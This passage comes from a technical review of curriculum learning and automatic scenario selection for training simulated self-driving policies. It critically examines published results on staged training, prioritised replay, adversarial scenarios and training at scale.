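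Training on the two tracks in turn produced a policy that covered 0.57 of a lap on Spring, and training on either track alone did worse. In another of the team's experiments, a policy trained only on the first track, Alpine-1, covered 0.14 of a lap on Spring, so Alpine-1 did not simply teach a skill that already worked there.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update can change the network, was also 50 to 100 times smaller in the second stage than in the Spring-only training. Smaller updates late in training can improve a policy by themselves, so a fairer comparison would have reduced the learning rate for the Spring-only policy too.

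Saleem and Kim (2026) run a more careful test in *CORAL*. Their car follows planned routes in CARLA's Town 5, where it must obey traffic lights but meets no other traffic. Training lasts 500,000 steps over five stages, with two schedules that advance together. The first lengthens the routes from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres and makes the rules stricter. For example, the car can spend 2.25 seconds on the pavement before the episode ends in the second stage, but only 0.7 seconds in the last.

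The second schedule changes the reward weights. The weight on progress towards the destination falls from 1.0 to 0.75, while the weight on following the planned route rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and the weight on obeying traffic rules rises from 0 to 1.0.

Saleem and Kim trained four policies: one with both schedules, one with each schedule alone, and one with neither. When a schedule was left out, the settings it controls stayed at their final values throughout training. All four policies then drove the same 100 full-length routes in the training town.

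| | Reward changes in stages | Final reward throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and rules change in stages | 99% success | 72% success |
| Full-length routes and strict rules throughout | 90% success | 55% success |

The policy trained with neither schedule practised the test task for all 500,000 steps. The policy trained with both practised it for only the last 150,000 but succeeded almost twice as often. The reward schedule helped more than the route schedule, raising the success rate by 27 or 35 percentage points compared with 9 or 17, depending on whether the other schedule was also used. The policy trained with neither had still learned to drive to some extent, since its failed drives covered about three quarters of the route on average.

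Each of the four results comes from a single training run. The fully staged policy's 99% success rate is probably not due to a lucky run, because Saleem and Kim also trained versions of that policy with different laser inputs, and these succeeded in 96% to 100% of drives. They did not train similar variants for the other three combinations, so a bad run there could have exaggerated the benefit of stages. The policy without stages may also have still been improving when training ended.

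Success here means reaching the destination. In later tests across eight towns, the fully staged policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met (35%), and these violations did not count as failures.

### Do stages also improve transfer?

Showing that stages make a hard task learnable is different from showing that they prepare a policy for levels it has never practised. In the notation used earlier, let h be the hardest training level and c′ a level outside the training range. The first claim compares a staged policy with one trained only at h:

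$$R(\pi_{\text{staged}}, h) > R(\pi_h, h).$$

The second compares it with a policy that practised the same range of levels in random order:

$$R(\pi_{\text{staged}}, c') > R(\pi_{\text{mix}}, c').$$

The Spring and CORAL experiments support the first claim. The fully staged CORAL policy also succeeded in 68% to 98% of drives in seven towns not used in its training. Saleem and Kim did not test the other three policies there, so we don't know whether the policy without stages would have lost more or less performance in the new towns.

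In *How to train a self-driving vehicle*, Mahmoud, Billing and colleagues (2023) compared training orders by testing the policies on new roads, and questioned whether training in stages adds much. They trained a simulated car to stay in its lane on 550-metre roads using deep Q-learning, which estimates the return of each possible action and usually picks the best. One policy trained repeatedly on a single road, another on 100 roads in random order, and a third on 100 roads that became gradually more winding.

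The team also trained a version of each with a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm keeps learning from. The table gives the average reward on 100 new roads as a share of the maximum. Policies score well if they keep the car centred and pointing along the lane.

| Training roads | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| One road, repeated | 79% | 62% |
| 100 roads in random order | 68% | 79% |
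| 100 roads, easy to hard | 82% | 72% |

The staged policy scored highest, but only three points above the policy trained on a single road. The single-road policy also completed all 100 test roads, so staged training could not have improved on its success rate. Training in random order did worst without replay, and was the only strategy that replay improved.

The staged and randomly ordered training differed in how tight the bends were, as well as in the order of the roads. In the staged training, the tightest bends had a radius of about 143 metres on the first 40 roads, 100 metres on the next 40 and 67 metres on the last 20. Any of the randomly ordered roads could have 67-metre bends. The staged policy therefore practised on gentler roads overall, which may have helped it as much as the order did.

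The replay results have similar problems. Training stopped once a policy had completed the required drives, so the versions with replay trained for about 230,000 to 245,000 steps, while the single-road policy without replay trained for 410,000. The buffer held only 1,000 steps, fewer than the 1,700 needed to complete one road, so it could preserve little experience from earlier roads. A larger buffer might have given different results. Most of the policies described here use PPO, which normally discards each batch of experience after using it, so these findings don't apply directly to them.

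### Five strategies in a racing game

Published rankings of training strategies can rest on very little evidence. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) compares several strategies in a modified version of Car Racing, a simple top-down game. The difficulty settings are how sharply the road bends and how many obstacles it has. A policy earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track, and loses 50 points for each obstacle it hits and a small amount for delays.

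Every policy was trained with PPO for a million steps, with five runs per strategy. Fixed training used only the easiest level. The random mix drew from the full range of levels, and the planned stages raised the upper limits steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. Self-paced learning moved towards harder levels as the policy improved.

Ray's own method also adapts to the policy, as some curricula for dense traffic do. It uses the network's estimate of future reward to find which setting makes the task harder, then raises the upper limit of that setting. Training still covers everything from the easiest level up to the current limits.

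Ray tested each policy on 500 tracks from the full range. The averages below are Ray's, and the spread is the standard deviation calculated from the five training runs.

| Strategy | Average score | Spread between runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level only | 540 | 135 | 306, 645 |
| Random mix | 557 | 87 | 404, 621 |
| Planned stages | 617 | 101 | 495, 702 |
| Self-paced | 528 | 194 | 214, 746 |
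| Ray's own method | 650 | 79 | 531, 710 |

The differences between the methods are too small compared with the spread to rule out chance, although Ray concludes that the new method consistently beats the others. The new method leads the random mix by 93 points (1.8 standard errors) and planned stages by 33 points (0.6 standard errors). Planned stages lead the random mix by 60 points (1 standard error). If that 60-point lead is real, an experiment would need about 40 training runs of each of those two methods to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

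The policies also differed in safety, which the score doesn't show. Policies trained at the easiest level hit 42% of the obstacles they met, compared with 14% for the random mix, 5% for planned stages and 7% for Ray's method. Practice with more obstacles very likely helped, but Ray doesn't give collision rates for each training run, so the differences between the last three can't be tested in the same way.

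The fixed policies may also have had an easier test. Dividing the average number of collisions by the share of obstacles hit suggests that they met about 4.4 obstacles per drive, while policies trained with each of the other strategies met about 8.3 over a similar length of track. The ratio of 4.4 to 8.3 is close to the ratio of the lowest obstacle density to the middle of the range. If the fixed policies drove only on tracks with few obstacles, their average of 540 is too high for a fair comparison.

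Ray repeated the comparison with a simulated two-legged walker. The new method scored 127, compared with 90 for training on only the easiest level and 111 for training on a random mix. Its lead over easiest-level training is 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its lead over the random mix is only 1.2 standard errors. In both games, the tests used only levels within the range covered by mixed and staged training, so the results can't show whether the new method transfers better to levels outside that range.

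### Whether later stages erase earlier skills

Once staged training moves on from a level, PPO receives no reward signal from it. The network uses the same parameters at every level, so updates that improve driving on the new level can worsen driving on the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In the mobile-robot study, training a mixed policy further on a single fault appears to have made it worse at handling other faults. The mixed policy succeeded in 87% of episodes on average across six faults and four severities. After 100,000 episodes on one fault, each resulting specialist did better on that fault. The specialists succeeded in 93% of episodes on average with their own faults, but in only 51% with other faults.

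The true drop may be smaller, because other results in the same paper don't fit this figure. In one test, Yilmaz and Aydogmus deliberately gave control to the wrong specialist whenever the system detected a fault. The robot still succeeded in 90.6% of episodes, compared with 95.4% with the right specialists. Many episodes were partly fault-free, but that hardly explains such a high rate.

The fault-free policy's results also differ between tests. It averaged about 50% with faults of severity 0.55 in the test that produced the 51%, but 77% in the main test at the same severity. The main test included fault-free episodes, but even if the policy had succeeded in all of them, it would still have averaged about 73% in the episodes with faults.

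The order of the stages can matter as much as their content. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with one weakened leg. They multiplied the leg's force by a factor k, so the leg was normal at k = 1 and useless at k = 0. One curriculum lowered k from 1.5, where the leg was stronger than normal, towards 0, and the other raised it from 0 towards 1.5. Both changed k when the robot's average reward had improved enough.

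Over five training runs, going from hard to easy gave better results than going from easy to hard, both with healthy legs and with k between 0 and 0.5. The adaptive hard-to-easy curriculum also beat a uniform random mix, which did worse than training with no weakened leg. Okamoto and colleagues describe an update rule that moves the lower and upper limits of k together, so the robot practises only one level at a time and never returns to earlier ones. The easy-to-hard robots therefore ended training with a leg that barely worked, and could no longer walk well even with healthy legs.

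The team checked this explanation by removing all levels below k = 0.5. The easy-to-hard robots improved, as expected, but so did those trained from hard to easy or on a random mix. Training on the hardest levels therefore hurt performance in any order, though ending on them probably hurt it more. The robots could also walk with an almost useless leg without having practised below k = 0.5, which is a rare example of transfer to harder levels.

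Robots that earned more reward did not always walk farther. Robots trained with a simpler hard-to-easy curriculum, which changed k on a fixed timetable, earned more reward than those trained without failures but walked less far. The reward included a point for every step without a fall, so robots could score well by moving cautiously.

Continuing to practise earlier levels should reduce forgetting, and Ray's experiment offers some evidence that it does. A variant of Ray's method that practised only near the current upper limits averaged 500, compared with 650 for the version that kept the easier levels. This difference of 2.6 standard errors would be fairly convincing if it were the only comparison, but Ray tested ten strategies and variants, so one gap of this size could arise by chance.

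A variant that started at the hardest levels and gradually added easier ones averaged 542. Four of its five training runs scored between 575 and 657, close to the results of Ray's main method, but the fifth scored only 199. Starting with hard levels may therefore work as well in most runs but sometimes prevent the policy from learning much. Five runs are too few to confirm this.

A driving policy can forget more when later training levels no longer include the earlier skills. A 150-metre route contains nearly everything that a 20-metre route does, so CORAL's route schedule probably causes little forgetting. A curriculum that moves from narrow streets to motorways is riskier, because the two need different steering. Testing the finished policy again on the earliest levels would reveal any forgetting and take little extra work. Santara and colleagues report how their staged policies drove on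 Spring, but not whether those policies could still drive on Alpine-1 or Corkscrew.

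## Letting the training process choose its own scenarios

When training stages are planned in advance, a person has to guess which scenarios are hard and when the policy is ready for them. Automatic selection instead measures how well the policy performs on each scenario and uses the results to choose what the policy trains on next.

### How prioritised replay works

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method that several driving curricula now use. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses whether to try a new scenario or repeat an old one. After the policy trains on the scenario as usual, the algorithm scores the scenario by how much the policy could still learn from it and records when it ran. When it repeats a scenario, it favours those with high scores and those that have waited longest. Without the second preference, a scenario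 that once scored low might never run again, even if the policy had since become worse at driving it.

Let r_i be scenario i's place in the ranking of scores, with 1 the highest, and let w_i be the time since it last ran. The chance of choosing it for a repeat is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{r_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j r_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The number ρ sets how much waiting time (staleness) counts, and β sets how strongly the choice favours the top of the ranking. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 1, choosing by score alone gives the top scenario 13% of the repeats and the bottom one about 1 in 7,500. If ρ = 0.1 and the bottom scenario has waited twice as long as average, its share rises to about 1 in 3,100.

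The original method scores each level by the average size of the errors in the value estimate, which PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the return the policy will get from its current situation. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that these errors are largest in levels the policy sometimes solves, because the outcome keeps changing. In levels it cannot solve, the network soon learns to predict failure. They tested the method on 16 arcade-style games with 200 training levels each, and it significantly improved performance on unseen levels in ten of them.

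### Regret and learnability

Later methods try to measure more directly how much the policy can still learn from a scenario. One measure, regret, is the best return any policy could achieve in the scenario minus the return the current policy achieves. It is zero if the policy already drives the scenario perfectly or if the scenario is impossible, because no policy could do better. Another measure, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in that scenario.

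If success earns 1 and failure 0, without discounting, the two measures compare as follows for a scenario that a perfect driver always completes.

| Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) explain learnability as p, the chance of a successful drive to learn from, multiplied by 1 − p, the room for improvement. Unlike regret, learnability gives no weight to a solvable scenario that the policy always fails. The policy has to improve on other scenarios until it occasionally succeeds in that one.

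Learnability is easy to estimate when the success rate p is near a half and hard when failures are rare. A policy that succeeds in a scenario 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten drives without a failure, which would give the scenario a learnability score of zero. At a 99% success rate, the chance is 90%. The score therefore becomes less useful as a policy becomes safer, which is when finding its remaining failures matters most.

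A more basic problem is that nobody knows the best achievable return in a complex scenario, so regret has to be estimated. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages the prediction errors in which the drive went better than the network predicted. Another, MaxMC, subtracts the network's predicted return from the highest return achieved in that scenario so far.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss, on a simulated robot that steers around walls using a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. They suspect that the network predicts returns poorly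 because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. When several robots shared the space, the existing methods did no better than a random mix of levels.

Their own method runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from them and half at random. It beat the random mix and the earlier methods in all four of their test environments. They judged each policy mainly by the levels where it did worst. To find these, they ran it ten times on each of 10,000 random but solvable levels. They then ran it again on the worst ones, because it may have done badly on some of them only by chance.

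### Recorded traffic at three scales

Koprulu and colleagues applied prioritised replay to recorded Waymo scenarios in GPUDrive. In their system, CL4AD, PPO trains a self-play policy for two billion steps, with 800 scenarios running at once. They trained policies on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenarios and tested them on scenarios not used in training. They compared the random mix with replay under seven scores, and with four simple rules that favoured dense traffic, sparse traffic, fast traffic or widely spaced vehicles.

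With 1,000 scenarios, prioritised replay reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than the random mix and in 77% less time. That works out to about 0.3 billion steps (roughly 9 hours on the team's hardware) for replay and about 1.3 billion steps (roughly 39 hours) for the random mix. Choosing the scenarios took about 1% of the training time. With 10,000 scenarios, the best versions of replay needed over 55% fewer steps than the random mix, and with 80,000, the best version needed 72% fewer.

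These comparisons use three training runs per method, or two for the largest set. For each score, the team chose whichever of four combinations of ρ and β made the policy succeed fastest on the test scenarios. The random mix has no such settings, so the comparison favours replay somewhat, though probably not by enough to explain a fourfold difference in speed.

Koprulu and colleagues found that training worked best with only a mild preference for top-ranked scenarios. Earlier work usually set β between 0.1 and 1, but they got better results with 2 or 4. With 1,000 scenarios, the top half of the ranking gets about 70% of the score-based repeats at β = 2 and about 60% at β = 4. The best curricula were therefore closer to a weighted random mix of scenarios than to an ordered sequence.

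With 1,000 scenarios, six of the seven scores clearly beat the random mix, including two that measured only how far the policy's driving differed from the recorded human's. Prediction error, Jiang and colleagues' original score, gave only a small advantage. MaxMC was the most reliable estimate of regret, although it had done badly in Rutherford and colleagues' test.

Scores based on regret also shifted towards dense traffic, while those based on success shifted towards sparse traffic. The shift towards sparse traffic comes from how CL4AD calculates p, as the share of cars in a scene that reach their destinations. If one car out of two fails, learnability is 0.25, but if one out of 50 fails, it is about 0.02. This definition also weakens the protection against impossible tasks, because a two-car scene in which one car can never reach its destination keeps the maximum score as long as the other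 car succeeds.

Favouring dense traffic worked as well as prioritised replay when there were 80,000 scenarios, and it requires no scoring during training. With 1,000 scenarios, replay reached the same success rate 66% faster than the dense-traffic rule. The other three rules did no better than the random mix at the largest scale.

### Faster learning or better driving?

CL4AD's main result is about training speed. The random mix also reached 99% success, so the final success rates could differ by only about one percentage point. In a test with 1,000 scenarios, four versions of replay stayed ahead of the random mix at every checkpoint, so replay may have a small final advantage, which could still mean a much longer time to failure.

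The test scenarios are too short to settle this. Waymo withholds most of each recording in its public test set, so the destinations in CL4AD's tests are only about one second of driving away. If each drive lasts one second, a 99% success rate means one failure every 100 seconds of driving, compared with one every 15 minutes for nine-second drives. Collisions also do not end an episode, so a policy can collide on the way and still count as successful.

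The random mix was closer to human driving than the seven replay versions on measures related to the map. Koprulu and colleagues tested the final policies from the 1,000-scenario set with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings (higher is closer). The random mix scored 0.69 overall, and the replay versions scored between 0.63 and 0.66. On the measure for leaving the road, the random mix scored 0.90, against 0.69 to 0.80 for the replay versions. The gap on this measure was wider when the policy drove one car among replayed traffic, at 0.80 against 0.42 to 0.65.

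The team treats these scores as measures of realism, but they may also reflect safety. The recorded drivers score 0.999 on the off-road measure, so a policy that scores 0.42 probably left the road much more often than they did. The drives in the main tests were too short for their near-zero off-road rates to rule this out. However, the replay versions stayed slightly closer to the recorded paths on average, and their collision scores were similar to the random mix's.

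### Generating and editing intersections in CARLA

CL4AD can only choose among recorded scenarios. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) built a system that also creates new ones. It places vehicles and obstacles on the roads around an intersection without traffic lights, scores the result by positive value loss, and stores it if the score is high enough. After the policy trains on a stored scenario, the system makes two random edits, such as adding a car or changing a destination. It keeps the edited version only if that version scores higher than the lowest-scoring scenario in the store. When choosing which scenario to repeat, the system gives a weight of 0.7 to the scenario's score and 0.3 to how long it has waited.

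Abouelazm and colleagues used PPO to train the policy to drive from camera images. They compared it with one policy trained on a fixed set of scenarios and another trained on a random mix, all for the same number of training steps. They tested all three at new intersections. Density here means the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Traffic density | Fixed set | Random mix | Automatic curriculum |
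|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% |

The policy trained with the curriculum had a higher success rate than the one trained on the random mix, by 9 percentage points in light traffic and 21 in heavy traffic. Both policies failed only by colliding, so the collision rate in heavy traffic was 44% with the curriculum and 65% with the random mix. The curriculum policy also drove slightly faster, so it did not avoid collisions just by slowing down.

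Each strategy appears to have had a single training run, and results varied considerably during training. At a density of 0.75, the random mix's success rate fell from 25% to 14% between two checkpoints before rising to 55%. Between the last two checkpoints it gained 12 points, while the curriculum policy gained two. The gap between them shrank from 33 points halfway through training to 13 at the end, so longer training might have narrowed it further. The curriculum's faster learning is clearer, since its policy did about as well after one million updates (58%) as the random mix did after two million.

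Late in training, the curriculum's scenarios also contained more vehicles and obstacles than those in the random mix. Some of the curriculum's advantage in heavy traffic may therefore come from practising in heavy traffic rather than from adapting to the policy. A comparison with a random mix weighted towards dense scenarios would have separated the two explanations, as the comparison with the dense-traffic rule did in CL4AD.

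### Other drivers that help or hinder

A curriculum can also change how the other drivers behave. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy, the teacher, to drive the other cars at intersections in CARLA. The driving policy under training is called the student. Each of the teacher's cars is rewarded partly for its own driving and partly by the student's reward multiplied by a setting, λ. At λ = 1 the cars help the student, at 0 they mostly pursue their own driving reward, and at −1 they try to obstruct the student. The student's reward counts mainly for nearby cars, with a weight of 0.61 at 5 metres and 0.01 at 15 metres.

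The student moves to a harder level when it succeeds in more than 75% of episodes and to an easier one when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. It also has a 30% chance of practising an earlier, easier level, to limit forgetting. The teacher and the student take turns training.

Abouelazm and colleagues compared this student with one trained in CARLA's standard rule-based traffic. Both drove at intersections they had not trained on.

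| Test traffic | Success: curriculum | Success: rule-based training | Collisions: curriculum | Collisions: rule-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Teacher, easiest | 65% | 43% | 31% | 38% |
| Teacher, medium | 45% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Teacher, hardest | 40% | 41% | 58% | 59% |

The paper describes the curriculum student as safer in rule-based traffic, but its figures show that this student had seven times as many collisions there as the student trained in that traffic. The student trained in rule-based traffic often waited for the junction to clear and ran out of time in 18% of episodes. The curriculum student never ran out of time and drove faster, at 2.2 m/s instead of 1.35 m/s. If only crashes count as failures, the student trained in rule-based traffic would last much longer in that traffic before failing.

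The curriculum student had a clearly higher success rate only at the easiest level, where most of the teacher's cars stood still to let the student pass. A student that waits for other cars can get stuck there, and the student trained in rule-based traffic again ran out of time in 18% of episodes, compared with 4% for the curriculum student. That difference accounts for 14 of the 22 percentage points between their success rates.

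At the medium and hardest levels, the curriculum did not improve the success rate, even though only the curriculum student had trained with the teacher's cars. The student may have had little practice at the hardest levels. Its success rate at the easiest level in the tests was 65%, below the 75% it needed to move up during training, though it may have done better at the intersections it trained on. The study doesn't show whether gradual progression helped, because no student trained on the teacher's levels in random order.

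### Keeping dangerous scenarios solvable

A system that searches for the scenarios where the policy performs worst will often find ones where a crash is unavoidable. Practising these teaches the policy little, and they can be common, as in Hart and Okhrin's random box.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tried to generate scenarios that are dangerous but solvable. They ran 480 Waymo recordings in the MetaDrive simulator, using 382 for training and 98 for testing. A generator changes the path of one vehicle to provoke a collision with the policy's car. The scenario counts as solvable if a rule-based expert, given every other vehicle's future path, avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

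The team then adjusted the generator to prefer paths the expert could handle. The number of unsolvable scenarios in their check fell from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96% to 99.9%. The scenarios remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after the change.

They trained policies for up to a million steps with TD3, the algorithm Hart and Okhrin used. The table gives crash rates on the test recordings, in ordinary traffic and with one vehicle trying to cause a collision, and shows how much those rates varied between training runs.

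| Training | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| Adversarial, unrestricted | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 |
| Adversarial, solvable | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| Solvable, with predicted difficulty | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

Restricting training to solvable scenarios lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by only 1.2 percentage points, less than the spread between runs. A large effect was unlikely because 96% of the scenarios were already solvable. The reduction from the first row of the table to the last is much clearer. If the risk is constant over an eight-second drive, this reduction raises the average time between crashes in ordinary traffic from about 39 to 64 seconds, which is still very short.

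Whether the expert crashes is also an imperfect test of whether a situation is solvable. A better driver might escape a situation in which the expert crashes, and the expert might avoid a crash only because it has information about what the other car will do, which a policy cannot have.

### When scores go out of date

A scenario's score is based on the policy that last drove it, so it can become outdated as the policy changes. In CL4AD's largest set, 800 of the 80,000 scenarios run at a time, and the system chooses a new batch every two million steps. An average scenario therefore waits about 100 batches, or 200 million steps, between visits, during which PPO updates the policy around 380 times. With 1,000 scenarios, the average wait is little more than one batch.

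Self-play makes old scores even less reliable. When an update changes how some cars drive, the others face new conflicts, so a scenario's difficulty can change even if its starting positions stay the same. Koprulu and colleagues found that choosing scenarios twice as often helped early in training. Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring scenarios out of 1,000 also helped at first, but it led to more collisions and road departures for about the first 600 updates. All versions reached the same success rate by update 1,400.

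Mei and colleagues tried to avoid outdated scores by predicting how the current policy would do in a scenario. They trained a network on earlier policies and their results. Its inputs are the actions the current policy would take in 149 standard situations and at 20 moments from an earlier drive in that scenario, and it estimates the policy's chance of success. Its predictions were right 73% of the time. Of the tenth of cases to which it gave the highest chance of failure, 88.5% ended in failure.

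The system chooses scenarios in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted success rate, so a scenario with a 5% success rate is 19 times as likely to come up as one with 95%. Sampling by learnability would make the two equally likely. Favouring likely failures makes sense only if nearly all the scenarios are solvable.

Choosing scenarios by the policy's past results gave a crash rate of 14.9% in ordinary traffic, no better than the 14.8% from choosing at random. Choosing by predicted results gave 11.8%. This is consistent with past results being out of date, but the three-point gain is only slightly larger than the spread between runs. Choosing by prediction also brought the crash rate below 16% in 564,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for unrestricted adversarial training. That is 41% fewer steps, not counting the driving needed to train the prediction network.

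### Evolving the training mix

All of these scores are indirect, because none measures how much better the policy drives after practising a scenario. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for whole mixes of training scenarios. They trained ten policies in MetaDrive for 25,000 steps, each on a different mix, and tested them on separate scenarios. They then created the next ten mixes from those that had produced the best drivers, keeping some unchanged and combining or altering others at random. The new policies started from the trained parameters of the best old ones, hence the reference to Lamarck, who thought offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life.

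After 12 rounds, the team averaged the most successful mixes into a fixed programme of six stages. It begins with dense car-following, moves to smooth, well-spaced traffic, and reaches fast, dense traffic in the third stage. The fourth stage has emptier roads with more complex edges, and the last two are calm, so the programme doesn't run from easy to hard. New policies can follow it for 300,000 steps instead of repeating the three-million-step search.

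Ye and colleagues compared the programme with three others, using five new training runs for each. The overall score, from 0 to 100, combines success, collisions and leaving the road on both test sets. nuScenes is a second collection of recorded driving.

| Training | Overall score | Waymo success | nuScenes success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 78.6 ± 1.6 | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 65.5% ± 4.6 |
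| Easy to hard, three stages | 79.8 ± 1.4 | 81.0% ± 2.9 | 66.5% ± 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 81.6% ± 2.0 | 66.5% ± 3.9 |
| Evolved six-stage programme | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 85.4% ± 2.3 | 69.2% ± 2.9 |

The evolved programme's lead in overall score is about three standard errors over adversarial training and nearly six over recorded traffic. Its shortfall from a score of 100 is 19% smaller than that of recorded traffic. The best policy from the original search had a 25% smaller shortfall, but it came from a single search. On nuScenes alone, the programme's lead in success is less than two standard errors over each of the other three, and adversarial training led to slightly fewer collisions (20% against 22%). The search had also used other nuScenes scenarios to choose the best mixes, so the nuScenes results don't test the programme on an entirely new kind of data.

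The results don't show which features of the programme matter. To illustrate how the mix of scenarios affects driving, Ye and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting point on different mixes. In the same test scenario, one crashed, one left the road and one succeeded. But the mixes differed in density, speed, smoothness and following distance all at once, and Ye and colleagues warn that the cases "do not establish a causal effect for any single scenario factor". No policy was trained on the six stages in a different order or all mixed together, so the benefit may come from the choice of scenarios rather than their order.

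### What selection cannot add

Automatic selection changes how often a policy trains on each scenario, but it cannot add conditions missing from the scenario pool, such as a longer steering delay. CL4AD's pool is a fixed set of recordings. The evolved programme used about 2,600 scenarios, made up of 400 Waymo recordings and variations generated from them. Mei and colleagues changed the path of one vehicle in each recording and kept the road as it was.

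Editing scenarios can widen the pool. The CARLA system did this by adding cars and moving destinations, but it could make only the kinds of change its designers allowed. Koprulu and colleagues propose similar edits to recorded traffic, such as changing starting speeds or adding vehicles. Each edited scene would still have to fit the road and be possible for the policy to drive through. More maps would also widen the pool, but selecting from existing scenarios can't add them.

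## Training at scale with many maps and simulated drivers

A policy can train on more roads, among more kinds of driver, or for longer. The largest projects increase all three together. A few smaller experiments changed one at a time, which makes the effect of each on transfer easier to see.

### More roads

In an early study, *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020), Li, Peng and colleagues trained driving policies in PGDrive, a simulator that assembles road networks by algorithm. Policies trained on more generated maps drove better on new ones.

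Cornelisse and colleagues measured the effect by training self-play policies on 10 to 50,000 maps, their term for scenarios from the Waymo recordings, while keeping the reward the same. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They then tested the policies ten times on each of 200 new scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed many others. The policy drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

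The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road, with the at-fault collision rate in brackets. In the last two columns, training also used a small amount of recorded human driving.

| Training maps | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 (46.2%) | 0.425 (34.6%) | 0.361 (39.6%) |
| 100 | 0.598 (29.9%) | 0.722 (18.0%) | 0.658 (24.0%) |
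| 1,000 | 0.868 (7.6%) | 0.897 (5.9%) | 0.886 (7.0%) |
| 10,000 | 0.891 (4.1%) | 0.926 (2.4%) | 0.906 (3.5%) |
| 50,000 | 0.908 (4.9%) | 0.931 (2.6%) | 0.935 (2.8%) |

Without human driving, increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 1,000 nearly tripled the score and cut at-fault collisions to a sixth. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 maps added only 0.04 to the score. At-fault collisions were slightly more common with 50,000 maps than with 10,000, but this may be chance, because each policy appears to come from a single training run. The pattern was the same against IDM traffic, where the score was 0.296 with 10 maps, 0.842 with 1,000 and 0.893 with 50,000.

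A policy trained on ten maps gets more than six years of simulated driving on each nine-second scene, compared with about 11 hours for one trained on 50,000 maps, so it has ample opportunity to memorise the scenes. The small gain beyond 1,000 maps is consistent with the CL4AD results, in which 1,000 scenarios were enough for 99% success on new ones, although the destinations were only about a second's drive away.

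Small gains in score can still matter for time to failure. If every drive lasted nine seconds, the average time between at-fault collisions would be about 1.9 minutes with 1,000 maps and 3 minutes with 50,000. Many drives end sooner, so the true times are probably shorter. These are deliberately difficult scenes, however. On ordinary ones, the at-fault rate fell from 14% with ten maps to about 2% or less with 50,000. (The paper gives both 0.5–1% and 2.1% for the policy without human driving.)

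Each "map" here includes its own starting positions, destinations and number of road users as well as the roads, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the roads themselves. Placing new traffic on the same ten roads would separate the effect of the roads from that of the traffic.

### What a little human driving adds

To use the human recordings, Cornelisse and colleagues first train a network to imitate them. They then freeze this imitator and add a penalty to the self-play objective:

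$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here τ is the imitator, π_θ is the policy and o is an observation the policy receives while driving. The term D_KL is zero when both give every action the same probability, and grows large when the policy assigns near-zero probability to actions to which the imitator assigns a high probability. The weight λ is 0.075.

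After learning from 30 minutes of recordings, the imitator scored only 0.37 on ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, while the policy that trained with its help on 50,000 maps scored 0.97. The second policy's skill therefore comes mostly from self-play, and the recordings make its driving style more human.

With 10 or 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving raised the score by 0.11 to 0.12, a substantial gain but smaller than the gain from having ten times as many maps. Three hours helped less than 30 minutes in both cases. This may be due to chance, or an imitator with more data may make more confident predictions, so that the same λ restricts the policy more. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the imitator's properties affect the result.

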